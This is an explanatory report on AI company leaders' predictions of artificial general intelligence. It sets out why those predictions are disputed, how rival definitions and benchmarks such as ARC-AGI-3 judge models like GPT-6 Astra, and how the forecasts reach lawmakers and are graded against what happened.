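# AI companies' predictions of artificial general intelligence: why they are disputed and how they affect regulation

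## What an AGI prediction says and why lawmakers hear it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work. There is no agreed test for it. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, traces definitions back to 1997, and companies still choose their own. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field.

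Only a few companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Sam Altman leads OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Dario Amodei leads Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, is its best-known public figure. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells AI chips to much of the industry. By April 2025 the heads of all three model developers had predicted AGI within five years, as Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues noted in *AI 2027* (2025). Many academic researchers regard such statements as marketing, as Barfield reported in *Startups and academics clash* (2025).

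In the AI field, a timeline is a belief about when some level of AI will arrive. Short timelines often rely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, writes in *Beyond the AI hype*, a primer for policymakers and their staff, that AI can contribute to its own development by improving chips, generating training data and finding more efficient algorithms.

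Kokotajlo and colleagues express the effect as a multiplier. At 1.5, a company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI's help as it would in a week and a half without it. At 100, gains that would have taken human researchers five to ten years would take 18 to 37 days, after which diminishing returns and physical limits would slow progress again. Anyone who expects a multiplier like that has reason to distrust a date predicted by extending past trends in a straight line.

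By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were running AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) for 3.1 workdays per human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). But people still set the priorities and judged the results, and the company did not expect research as a whole to speed up in proportion to agent use.

### Forecasts, targets, scenarios and announcements

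Two statements can contain the same year and commit the speaker to very different things.

A forecast gives the chance of an event by a certain date, so people can score it afterwards. In February 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Amodei for dates in *We are near the end of the exponential*. Amodei gave a 90% chance of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years and roughly even odds of it within one to three years, though he called the shorter estimate a hunch. The phrase is his shorthand for AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies, which is more than most definitions of AGI require.

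A target is a date by which a company intends to build something. For example, OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) described this as a system that could set its own research questions. OpenAI's earlier target was a "research intern", which instead carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. OpenAI promised the intern for September 2026 and, by its own measurements, delivered it on time.

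A target directs staff and money, but it is not an estimate of how likely success is. A company can sensibly aim for a date that it has a one-in-three chance of meeting. OpenAI's March 2028 target is also for an automated researcher, not AGI. When Altman set out the goal in October 2025, he said the company would define what it meant by an automated researcher and would not try to "satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*.

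A scenario is a story written to explore a possibility. *AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose systems progress during 2027 from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing humans at every task. It describes itself as "one of many possible futures". Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that vague claims are more likely to come true, but a detailed story gives people specific hypotheses to examine, even if that particular story is unlikely. Each added step makes the whole story less likely. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance of the whole story is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%.

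In September 2026, after OpenAI unveiled its model GPT-6 Astra, Huang declared that "AGI has arrived", as Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. He made the claim in a post on X, and researchers went on debating whether it was true, according to Kanchwala, in *'AGI Has Arrived'*. His announcement was a claim about the present, so waiting will not settle the debate, which depends on what he meant by AGI and what the model could already do.

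### What a complete forecast contains

A complete forecast states an event, a date, a probability and the conditions it depends on. Company statements often lack at least one of these. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy that it expected "powerful AI systems" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. This gives a date and a loose description of an event. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, tried to turn the statement into a checkable forecast and had to add a good deal to it.

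Redwood Research proposed defining the predicted event as AI that could automate nearly all AI research, nearly all the remote work of most scientific laboratories, and the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. It would count the prediction as clearly wrong if AI could do none of these by the start of July 2027. The probability was less clear, because "we expect" suggests more than 50%, while "could", which Anthropic and Amodei had used elsewhere, might mean 25%. Two officials who read the filing carefully could have reached probabilities that differed by a factor of two. Redwood Research assumed the prediction meant about 50% and gave its own estimate as 6%.

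Amodei's answers to Patel were fuller. He attributed about half of the missing 10% to shocks such as an invasion of Taiwan, the destruction of chip factories or turmoil inside several companies, and the other half to tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. Later in the same conversation, he raised the ten-year chance to "99%, 95%". Going from 90% to 99% cuts the implied chance that he is wrong from one in ten to one in a hundred.

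He also distinguished the arrival of the technology from its effect on the economy. He said trillions of dollars in revenue might follow a year or two after the "country of geniuses", or conceivably five. The distinction matters to lawmakers because a law about dangerous capabilities has to be ready when the technology exists in a laboratory, while one about mass unemployment isn't needed until employers adopt it.

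The conditions also include what governments and companies do. If a forecaster assumes no new restrictions and a parliament then passes some, a resulting delay does not show that the forecast was bad. Targets have conditions too. OpenAI says it will slow or stop development if it cannot make its systems safe enough, and in the summer of 2026 it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after a security incident.

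Probabilities matter most when two people appear to agree. Suppose that at the end of 2026 Anna and Ben both think AGI is as likely as not to arrive by the end of 2036. That year is their median date. Anna thinks present methods will either succeed soon or stall for a long time. Ben expects many obstacles and steady progress through them. The numbers are invented:

| Chance that AGI has arrived | by end of 2029 | by end of 2036 | by end of 2050 |
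|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 30% | 50% | 65% |
| Ben | 5% | 50% | 90% |

If a reporter asks for a single year, Anna and Ben will both answer 2036. But Anna sees a 30% chance that AGI will arrive within three years, while Ben sees a 5% chance. By their estimates, those are also the chances that a law that takes three years to write and bring into force will come too late.

The most likely single year can also mislead. Anna's 30% might consist of 8% for 2027, 12% for 2028 and 10% for 2029, followed by about 3% for each of the next seven years. Her most likely year would be 2028, eight years before her median, but she would think there is an 88% chance that AGI will not arrive that year.

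This is roughly what happened to *AI 2027* in the press. Its title named the year that its writers thought most likely when they published it in April 2025. Their medians were later, at 2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, and 2031 for Lifland. In January 2026 AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, corrected several newspapers in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The Guardian and others had implied that the group was confident of 2027. They had then compared that year with newer median forecasts, which could make the group's change of mind look larger than it was. AI Futures Project conceded that it had not displayed its original medians very prominently.

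### How predictions reach lawmakers

Predictions reach lawmakers most formally through testimony, in which a company leader answers a legislative committee's questions on the record. Companies also make written submissions to government. Anthropic's March 2025 submission to the White House, for example, included both recommendations for the AI action plan and a prediction of when the technology would arrive.

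Essays address lawmakers and the public at once. In January 2026 Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", which urged US policymakers to wake up to the risks of powerful AI. Fortune (2026) reported his view that such systems could arrive within one to two years and might be the most serious national security threat in a century. Interviews also reach officials, who sometimes conduct them. *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (Allen, 2026), an Axios interview with Altman, was published the day after US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick interviewed him.

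Predictions that reach lawmakers through lobbying are the hardest to trace, because companies' representatives meet lawmakers and their staff in private. US disclosure rules require reports of who paid whom to lobby on which subjects, but not of what anyone said about when AGI might arrive.

Governments also hear predictions secondhand. The Centre for Future Generations told its readers in government to take seriously the prospect of transformative impact "within years rather than decades". A company can also link a proposed law to its own target. When OpenAI reported progress towards its automated researcher, it argued that it and its competitors should be legally required to track such progress in public.

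Lawmakers have practical reasons to listen. A date bears on how long they have to act, and the companies see evidence that outsiders do not, such as how well unreleased models perform and how much research AI already does. But lawmakers may still doubt the predictions. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on the future of AI at Cambridge University, told Barfield that talk of super-AI provokes an "immune reaction" because it sounds like science fiction. He thought the subject deserved planning even if the companies' dates were too optimistic, just as governments would put some time into planning if there were a chance that aliens would arrive by 2030.

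His remark separates two questions that public argument tends to confuse, whether the prediction is credible and what would follow for law if it were. Redwood Research gave Anthropic's date a 6% chance but still held that society was "massively underpreparing", because it thought AI at least that powerful was more likely than not within ten years. Someone else might accept Anthropic's date and still oppose a particular bill because they think it would not reduce the danger or would give the wrong people control of the technology.

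## Why there is no agreed test for AGI

Scoring a prediction of AGI requires first deciding what would count as AGI, and OpenAI's own leaders treated the term very differently in 2026. On 3 September, the company released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". He believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Fried, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Shortly before, Altman had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast (Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026).

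Two users could agree about everything Astra can do and still give Brockman opposite answers, because the main definitions measure different things.

### Outperforming people at paid work

Under OpenAI's charter, AGI must be "highly autonomous" and outperform people at "most economically valuable work". This rules out a system that needs a person to check every step or that only matches human performance. The phrase "most economically valuable work" is harder to apply. Paid work includes nursing, building and cooking, so a model that can only operate a computer could outperform every office worker and still might not qualify.

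Fortune (2025) paraphrased OpenAI's definition of AGI as performing most economically valuable cognitive tasks as well as a human or better. The definition in OpenAI's charter is not limited to cognitive tasks, and it requires AI to outperform humans. Fortune's two small changes make the definition much easier to meet.

Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the charter's wording contains a value judgement, since wages, regulation and institutions all affect which work counts as valuable. AI can also change which work counts. If a model translates documents for almost nothing, translation becomes a smaller share of economically valuable work, and more of what remains is work that models do badly.

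There is little evidence on whether Astra meets this definition. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests tasks on a computer desktop and gives partial credit. It also reports a score of 41.4% on AutomationBench, one of its tests of professional work, more than double the 18.1% of OpenAI's previous model. But these results compare Astra with other models rather than with people, as the charter's definition requires. OpenAI's GDPval test comes closer because it measures economically valuable real-world work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* pointed out that the launch materials left it out. The omission leaves the claim without its most direct evidence, though it does not show that Astra would have done badly.

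In *Our vision for the future of AGI*, OpenAI defined AGI more loosely, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Johnson asked which humans, at what, and with which tools. Astra helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 186 of each other, improving on the previous best figure of 240. Very few people could do that. Yet Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, said he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He could be right despite the proof, and the word "generally" gives no way to weigh such failures against it.

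### Matching a person's abilities

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a set of levels in place of a single threshold. The levels combine how well a system performs with how wide a range of tasks it covers. They run from Level 0, which is no AI, to Level 5, "superhuman", at which a system outperforms everyone. Between them are:

- emerging, equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better
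- competent, at least as good as the median skilled adult
- expert, at the 90th percentile of skilled adults
- virtuoso, at the 99th percentile

Each level has a narrow and a general version. According to the summary in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo were virtuoso narrow AI, but nobody had yet built virtuoso AGI.

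Astra's work on prime numbers would put it near the top in mathematics, but its general level depends on which other tasks are included, and the 2023 proposal did not include a finished set of tests. Google DeepMind returned to the problem in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which argues that a lack of empirical grounding makes it hard for researchers to communicate progress and for policymakers to design good rules. The paper proposes a classification of the human mental abilities that an AGI should be able to match.

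Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" for the Nobel-level system behind his "country of geniuses". In a 2024 essay he wrote that it would have no body but could use a computer as a remote worker would, and could direct robots and laboratory equipment. Astra's mathematical results fit the Nobel standard in one field. There is weaker evidence that Astra can work alone for days or weeks, as Amodei's definition requires, since the OSWorld tasks took it about 40 minutes each in OpenAI's simulations.

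*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most detailed test. It defines AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The test is adapted from those psychologists use on people, which are based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model that divides intelligence into broad abilities. To count as AGI, a system must score all 100 points, 10 for each of ten abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed.

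GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models got zero for storing long-term memories. A model that gets zero in that area can't score above 90 in total. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even a score of 90 would be misleading, because a system that couldn't retain anything new would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the ten separate scores along with the total.

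Their paper predates Astra, which would be hard to grade. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, Astra can search earlier parts of a session and keep notes when the session outgrows the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The paper's memory tests include recalling yesterday's grocery list and applying a format agreed earlier in the week, and a model with good notes might pass both. But Hendrycks and colleagues argue that long contexts and search tools can hide a missing ability to learn from experience, so graders could disagree about whether to award points when a model relies on notes.

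*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, finds another ambiguity in this kind of test. The definition does not specify whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when prompted. The difference would matter to an employer who wants a worker to notice problems unasked.

The four main definitions also differ in how they treat physical work, learning on the job, reliability and adoption, by which economists mean actual use by employers and the public:

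| Definition | Physical work | Learning on the job | Reliability | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Unclear | Only where the work needs it | Only as part of outperforming people | Left out |
| Google DeepMind's levels | Left out | Included | No separate measure | Left out |
| Amodei's "powerful AI" | Only by directing machines | Not specified | Not specified | Left out |
| Ten-ability test | Left out | Included, as memory storage | Partly, as avoiding false statements | Left out |

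Reliability is easy to overlook because a system can perform well on average and still make rare, serious errors. A system could draft contracts better than 90% of lawyers and still invent a clause in one contract out of fifty. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, that he had asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to watch over it for three hours. GPT-5.6 is older than Astra, so the episode is weak evidence about Astra, but it shows how a model can complete a task without being usefully autonomous.

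Brockman relied partly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, counts a system as AGI if it can learn every skill that people can learn and is just as efficient at learning them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard set-up, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with a set-up that also preserved its hidden reasoning from one step to the next. With the second set-up, Astra needed fewer moves on 96% of levels than the median person who completed the level.

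OpenAI reported the 99.9% score in its announcement. But ARC Prize believes that an AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard set-up, and Astra fell well short under those conditions. When the foundation launched the test, it also said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, partly because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. It described Astra as meaningful progress but did not call it AGI.

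### A definition with money attached

For several years, the meaning of AGI affected who would own and profit from OpenAI's technology. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019, and the companies' agreement let OpenAI alone decide when it had reached AGI. Fortune reported that people saw this as possible leverage to end or change Microsoft's rights, and that Microsoft worried OpenAI might declare AGI too early.

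The two companies had considered counting a system as AGI if it could generate $100 billion in profit, according to press reports that Hendrycks and colleagues cite. Profit is easier to audit than whether a system is "generally smarter than humans", but it doesn't measure intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the iPhone has generated billions without being generally intelligent. A company could also build a system with every human ability and never profit from it, for example if it gave the system away.

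In October 2025 the companies gave an independent panel of experts the decision on whether AGI had been reached. They would share revenue until the panel verified AGI, according to OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at that point or in 2030, whichever came first, according to Lockwood's notes on the deal. Microsoft would keep its access to OpenAI's models until 2032, even if some of them were AGI. The panel took the decision away from a company with a stake in the answer, but the experts would still have needed a definition of AGI, and any dispute about autonomy, memory or physical work could have affected how long the companies shared revenue.

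The arrangement lasted six months. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition and the process had not changed, according to a timeline of the clause by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). In April they announced that OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", in OpenAI's words. Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. That month Altman published new company principles that gave AGI less prominence than the 2018 charter had, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

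When reporters asked Brockman in September whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). A year earlier, the same announcement could have started a dispute over Microsoft's rights. Because it no longer had contractual consequences, it is weak evidence that OpenAI had applied any particular test.

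### How a flexible word protects a prediction

Suppose a chief executive said in 2024 that AGI would arrive by the end of 2026. That statement would allow the executive to respond to Astra in either of two ways. The executive could quote Brockman and declare the prediction fulfilled or, if it were more convenient for AGI to be in the future, cite Walsh or ARC Prize and move the date to 2028.

In March 2026, Huang defined AGI as the ability to create a $1 billion company, but as Roytburg noted, his September post announcing AGI's arrival did not mention that test. Gil Luria, a technology analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told her that Astra might in theory be able to build such a company, but he called the idea "a hypothetical" until one person with a model, or an AI agent alone, does it.

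Brockman's suggestion that AGI's arrival might be "about this model" was also vague. On an overall index of AI performance in OpenAI's announcement, Astra scored 61.2, barely above the company's previous model (60.9) and below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (65.7). Astra made much larger gains on other tests, but if AGI begins at some level of general ability, this index gives no reason to think that Astra was the model that crossed it.

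Sceptics can use the same freedom to postpone AGI indefinitely. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, accuses Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, of doing this. Marcus helped write the ten-ability definition, but Forrester objects that he then turned to a harder list of ten requirements from a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. The objection is fair for one item on that list, an Oscar-calibre screenplay, because few well-educated adults could write one.

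Forrester based its verdict on criteria it had published in August 2025, which described software that pursues goals on its own across different fields by learning new skills. Publishing the criteria in advance makes them harder to change after seeing the result, but nobody else has to accept them. When people on X were claiming that GPT-5.3, a much earlier OpenAI model than Astra, was AGI, Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* reviewed the most prominent definitions and concluded that AI was still worse than almost all humans at some mental tasks.

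Johnson doubted that Astra was AGI because there was no stable definition or measure to judge it by. If she is right, critics also cannot show that a prediction of AGI has failed when the prediction does not define the term.

Governments can also change what a word means. On 29 September 2026 President Trump made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's official term for AI by executive order, and he asked Congress to adopt the term in law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence the same day, as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

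Researchers reserve "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than the best people, but if "Super Intelligence" replaced "AI", it would also describe ordinary software that agencies already use. An official could then truthfully say that a department had adopted Super Intelligence even though no laboratory had built a superintelligence in the researchers' sense. Lawmakers who wanted rules for the far more capable systems would have to describe those systems' abilities in the statute, because the name alone would no longer identify them.

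### Milestones that do not depend on the word

Many forecasters reply that the lack of an agreed test for AGI matters little, because they can predict specific abilities instead. OpenAI described its automated research intern by the work it would do, and some researchers survey experts about when AI will be able to do particular tasks or jobs.

Hendrycks and colleagues list several such milestones. "Pandemic AI" could design and produce a new pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. "Cyberwarfare AI" could plan and carry out complex attacks on power grids, financial systems or defence networks. "Recursive AI" could run the whole process of AI research without people and produce markedly better systems. Any of these might arrive before or after AGI. A legislator worried about engineered diseases can therefore ask about that danger directly, without deciding whether a model with no long-term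 memory is generally intelligent.

Whether Astra was AGI, for example, made no difference to how OpenAI released it. In the same week as Brockman's announcement, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. Fried explained that this means the model can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI had already slowed Astra's release to add safety tests, and it limited the model's most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

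Someone still has to judge whether a specific milestone has been met. OpenAI wrote the cybersecurity threshold and decided when its own model had crossed it, much as it once had the sole right to declare AGI. Scores also depend on test conditions. Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same games under different conditions. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that companies sometimes train models on material very similar to the test questions, which raises scores without an equal gain in ability. They suggest rephrasing questions or using new ones that test the same skill.

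The reply is most convincing for dangers that depend on a few abilities, but mass unemployment depends on a great many. The milestone on the list closest to mass unemployment is "Replacement AI", which does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Anyone who predicts a date for that has to say which tasks count and how many are enough. OpenAI's charter has the same problem with "most economically valuable work".

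## What company leaders predicted and what happened

Some company leaders have predicted that AI would have specific abilities by specific dates, and a few of those dates have passed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that checks prominent predictions against published evidence, had settled five predictions by 15 August 2026, grading one as a hit and four as misses. Three of the misses were predictions by heads of AI companies: Amodei on how much code AI would write, Elon Musk of xAI on AI smarter than any person, and Altman on AI agents in the workplace.

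The leaders have also made predictions that are not due yet or that have no date, and several have changed their minds:

| Speaker | When and where | Prediction | Stated confidence | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | March 2024, X | AI smarter than any single person in 2025 | "Probably" | January 2026: by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | 2024, public talk | AI that passes every human test by 2029 | No probability | August 2026: AGI already achieved for many tasks |
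| Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist | 2024 | Human-level AI about a decade away | No probability | Still open |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025, blog | First AI agents "join the workforce" in 2025 | "May" | None |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | January 2025, podcast | AI that can work as a mid-level engineer in 2025 | "Probably" | July 2025: superintelligence is in sight, with no date |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 2025 | AGI in five to ten years | No probability | January 2026: about 50% by 2030 |
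| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | March 2025, public talk | AI writing 90% of code in three to six months | No probability | February 2026: it happened "at least at some places" |
| Anthropic | March 2025, White House submission | Powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | "Expect" | February 2026: Amodei gives even odds of one to three years |
| Sam Altman | September 2025, Die Welt | Models by 2030 that do things people cannot | "Very surprised" otherwise | August 2026: see last row |
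| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Early 2026, Forbes | AGI is not close | No date or probability | None |
| Sam Altman | August 2026, TIME | AGI inside OpenAI by the end of 2026 | No probability | Not yet due |

### How the dates moved

Altman's statements are hard to treat as revisions of one forecast, because he keeps changing the event he is predicting. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He also thought superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, which is at least five years. Later that month, after rumours of a breakthrough at OpenAI, he told his followers that the company had not built AGI and would not deploy it the next month, Fortune (2025) reported. In September he told the German newspaper Die Welt that OpenAI's newest model was already smarter than he was, according to Fortune (2025). In the same interview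 he said he would be very surprised not to see "extraordinarily capable models" by 2030.

Early in 2026, Sam Altman told Forbes that OpenAI had "basically built AGI, or very close to it". Microsoft's Satya Nadella replied, "I don't think we are anywhere close to AGI". A few days later, Altman explained that he had meant the remark spiritually rather than literally, according to *Sam Altman and Satya Nadella Debate AGI Progress and OpenAI Microsoft Relationship*, a summary of the exchange. Nadella had an interest in the question, because Microsoft still stood to lose some of its rights to OpenAI's research if an expert panel verified AGI.

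In New Delhi that February, Altman said AGI felt close. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close* reported that he also suggested data centres might hold most of the world's intellectual capacity by the end of 2028, though nobody has a way to measure that. In another interview, Windows Central reported, he proposed that everyone agree that AGI "kinda went whooshing by" and move on to defining superintelligence.

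In July 2026, he said on a podcast that the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control, had already begun. "We are now, like, in the singularity", he said, according to Fortune (2026). On another podcast, released on 6 December, he described it as still to come, saying that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) points out that the singularity has no agreed threshold. Nobody can therefore check whether either remark was right.

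Altman's August 2026 prediction to TIME has a clearer deadline. TIME published its interviews with OpenAI's leaders on 26 August in *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026). Altman gave the end of 2026 as the date for AGI, according to *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. But the prediction is about a system inside OpenAI, which outsiders may be unable to test. Eight days after the interview appeared, Brockman told reporters that it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun, as Siegler noted. Altman could therefore claim success by pointing to Astra or an unreleased model.

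Amodei has also changed his dates, but the event he predicts has stayed roughly the same. In a 2024 essay, he wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. When Patel reminded him of that window in February 2026, Amodei called his date a hunch and said he would not be surprised to be wrong by a year or two. His new range ran from February 2027 to February 2029. If "expect" in Anthropic's submission meant even odds, as Redwood Research assumed, his median date slipped by one to two years in eleven months.

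He told Patel, "I don't believe we're basically at AGI", and argued that if a country of geniuses existed in a data centre, "everyone in Washington would know it". This test is less exact than a benchmark, but it is hard to pass by changing the definition of AGI.

Huang announced AGI by lowering the standard for it. His prediction that AI would pass every human test by 2029 is still open. On an earnings call in August 2026, he said instead that AGI had already been achieved for many tasks, citing AVO, an Nvidia system that had scored 100% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. 新智元 explained that AVO ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.16% without it. Nvidia had added a permanent memory and a supervising program that redirected the model when it kept repeating itself without making progress. François Chollet, who created the test, objected within hours that Nvidia had used the public demonstration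 games, and that a perfect score on those was not a perfect score on the benchmark. Even if the result had counted, "AGI for many tasks" is a strange idea, because AGI is supposed to differ from other AI by being general.

### Three predictions that have come due

If a predicted event does not happen by the deadline, it may still happen later, or it may never happen. Until it happens, nobody can know whether the prediction was wrong only about the date. The difference matters to anyone preparing for the event, because a prediction with the wrong date can still be a useful warning.

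In March 2025, Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest. AI Forecast Ledger grades the prediction as a miss, but Amodei told Patel that it had come true at Anthropic and for many programmers who used its models. They disagree mainly because Amodei did not specify whose code he meant. If he meant all code written anywhere, reaching 90% at some companies is not enough, and Amodei claimed no more than that. Anthropic is also one of the companies where AI is most likely to write most of the code, because it sells a coding model.

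He also misremembered the date. In February 2026 he said he had made the prediction "eight or nine months ago", but it had been eleven. On his dating, the deadline could have been as late as December 2025. The error seems innocent, but three months is a large difference for a forecast of three to six months.

Amodei complained that some people had misread his prediction as a claim that companies would no longer need 90% of their software engineers. He called the share of lines written by AI "a very weak criterion" and listed harder ones, including AI doing 90% of an engineer's tasks from start to finish and, much further on, a 90% fall in demand for engineers.

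AI can write 90% of an engineer's code without making the engineer much faster. For example, an engineer might spend 20 of every 100 hours writing code and the rest on design, testing and meetings. If AI writes 90% of the code instantly, the same work takes 82 hours, so the engineer is about 22% faster. Those numbers are invented, but Amodei estimated that coding models were speeding up work by perhaps 15–20% in total, compared with about 5% six months earlier. The prediction was close to true inside Anthropic, but it would have badly misled a lawmaker who heard "90% of code" and imagined programming jobs disappearing that autumn.

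For the industry as a whole, then, the prediction was wrong at its deadline. For a few companies it was right or somewhat late.

Musk's prediction is easier to check. In March 2024 he wrote on X that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. The best evidence for him comes from mathematics. In July 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. But several of the teenagers solved all six, so AI was not ahead of every person even there, and "smarter" surely covers more than mathematics. Amodei, who expects powerful AI very soon, told Patel weeks after Musk's deadline that it was "very clear" that a country of geniuses did not yet exist.

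Musk's miss counts a little less against him because he said "probably", and even good forecasters are wrong about some of the things they call probable. But in January 2026 he predicted the same thing for the end of that year, or 2027 at the latest. If that proves right, his first prediction will have been off by a year or two, but if he keeps postponing the date, the first miss will be harder to attribute to bad luck.

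Altman predicted that in 2025 the first AI agents might "join the workforce" and materially change what companies produce. AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss too. But Altman said only that this "may" happen, so he would not strictly be wrong if it didn't. "Join the workforce" is also vague, since it could mean that a few companies give agents real work or that agents become ordinary colleagues. Programmers were using agents in 2025, and by Amodei's account, large companies were buying Anthropic's Claude Code faster than they usually adopt new technology.

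But OpenAI's own records suggest that Altman's prediction came true about a year late for programming. OpenAI reported that at the start of 2026 the typical member of its research staff made only modest use of coding agents, and that until June all its research agents together ran for fewer hours than the human staff worked. Willison commented that 2026 was the year programming with agents "really took off" at OpenAI, as it had for almost everyone else. The prediction is harder to judge for most other jobs, because Altman never specified how much work an agent must do to count.

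AI Forecast Ledger's one-word verdicts leave out much of this. Its fourth miss shows how much a verdict depends on the test chosen. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. The site graded this by the number of radiologists in the United States, which rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024. The rise shows that his advice was bad, but not whether AI had become better than radiologists at reading scans, which is what he predicted. Demand for radiologists can grow even if AI outperforms them at that part of their job.

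In 2023, Amodei told Patel to expect systems within three years that would be hard to tell apart from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel agreed in 2026 that this had come true, but said he felt unsatisfied because he had assumed that such a system could also automate large parts of office work.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI is one of the few companies that have set a public target with a date and then reported on it. In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI would have an automated research intern by September 2026. On 6 September 2026 the company said that it had one, "according to our measurements". Later that month Altman omitted this qualification when he told developers at the company's annual conference, "We now have an AI research intern" (Constantin, 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*).

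Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, measured its own progress and published the result. It also noted that OpenAI's definition covers only well-defined tasks, allows a person to direct the work, and requires some tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days, rather than months.

The criticism is fair, but OpenAI did not invent the standard after seeing the results. In March 2026, six months before the deadline, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described an intern that could handle tasks of a few days. However, OpenAI did not publish a list of tasks, a pass mark or a limit on human help, any of which would have let outsiders check the result.

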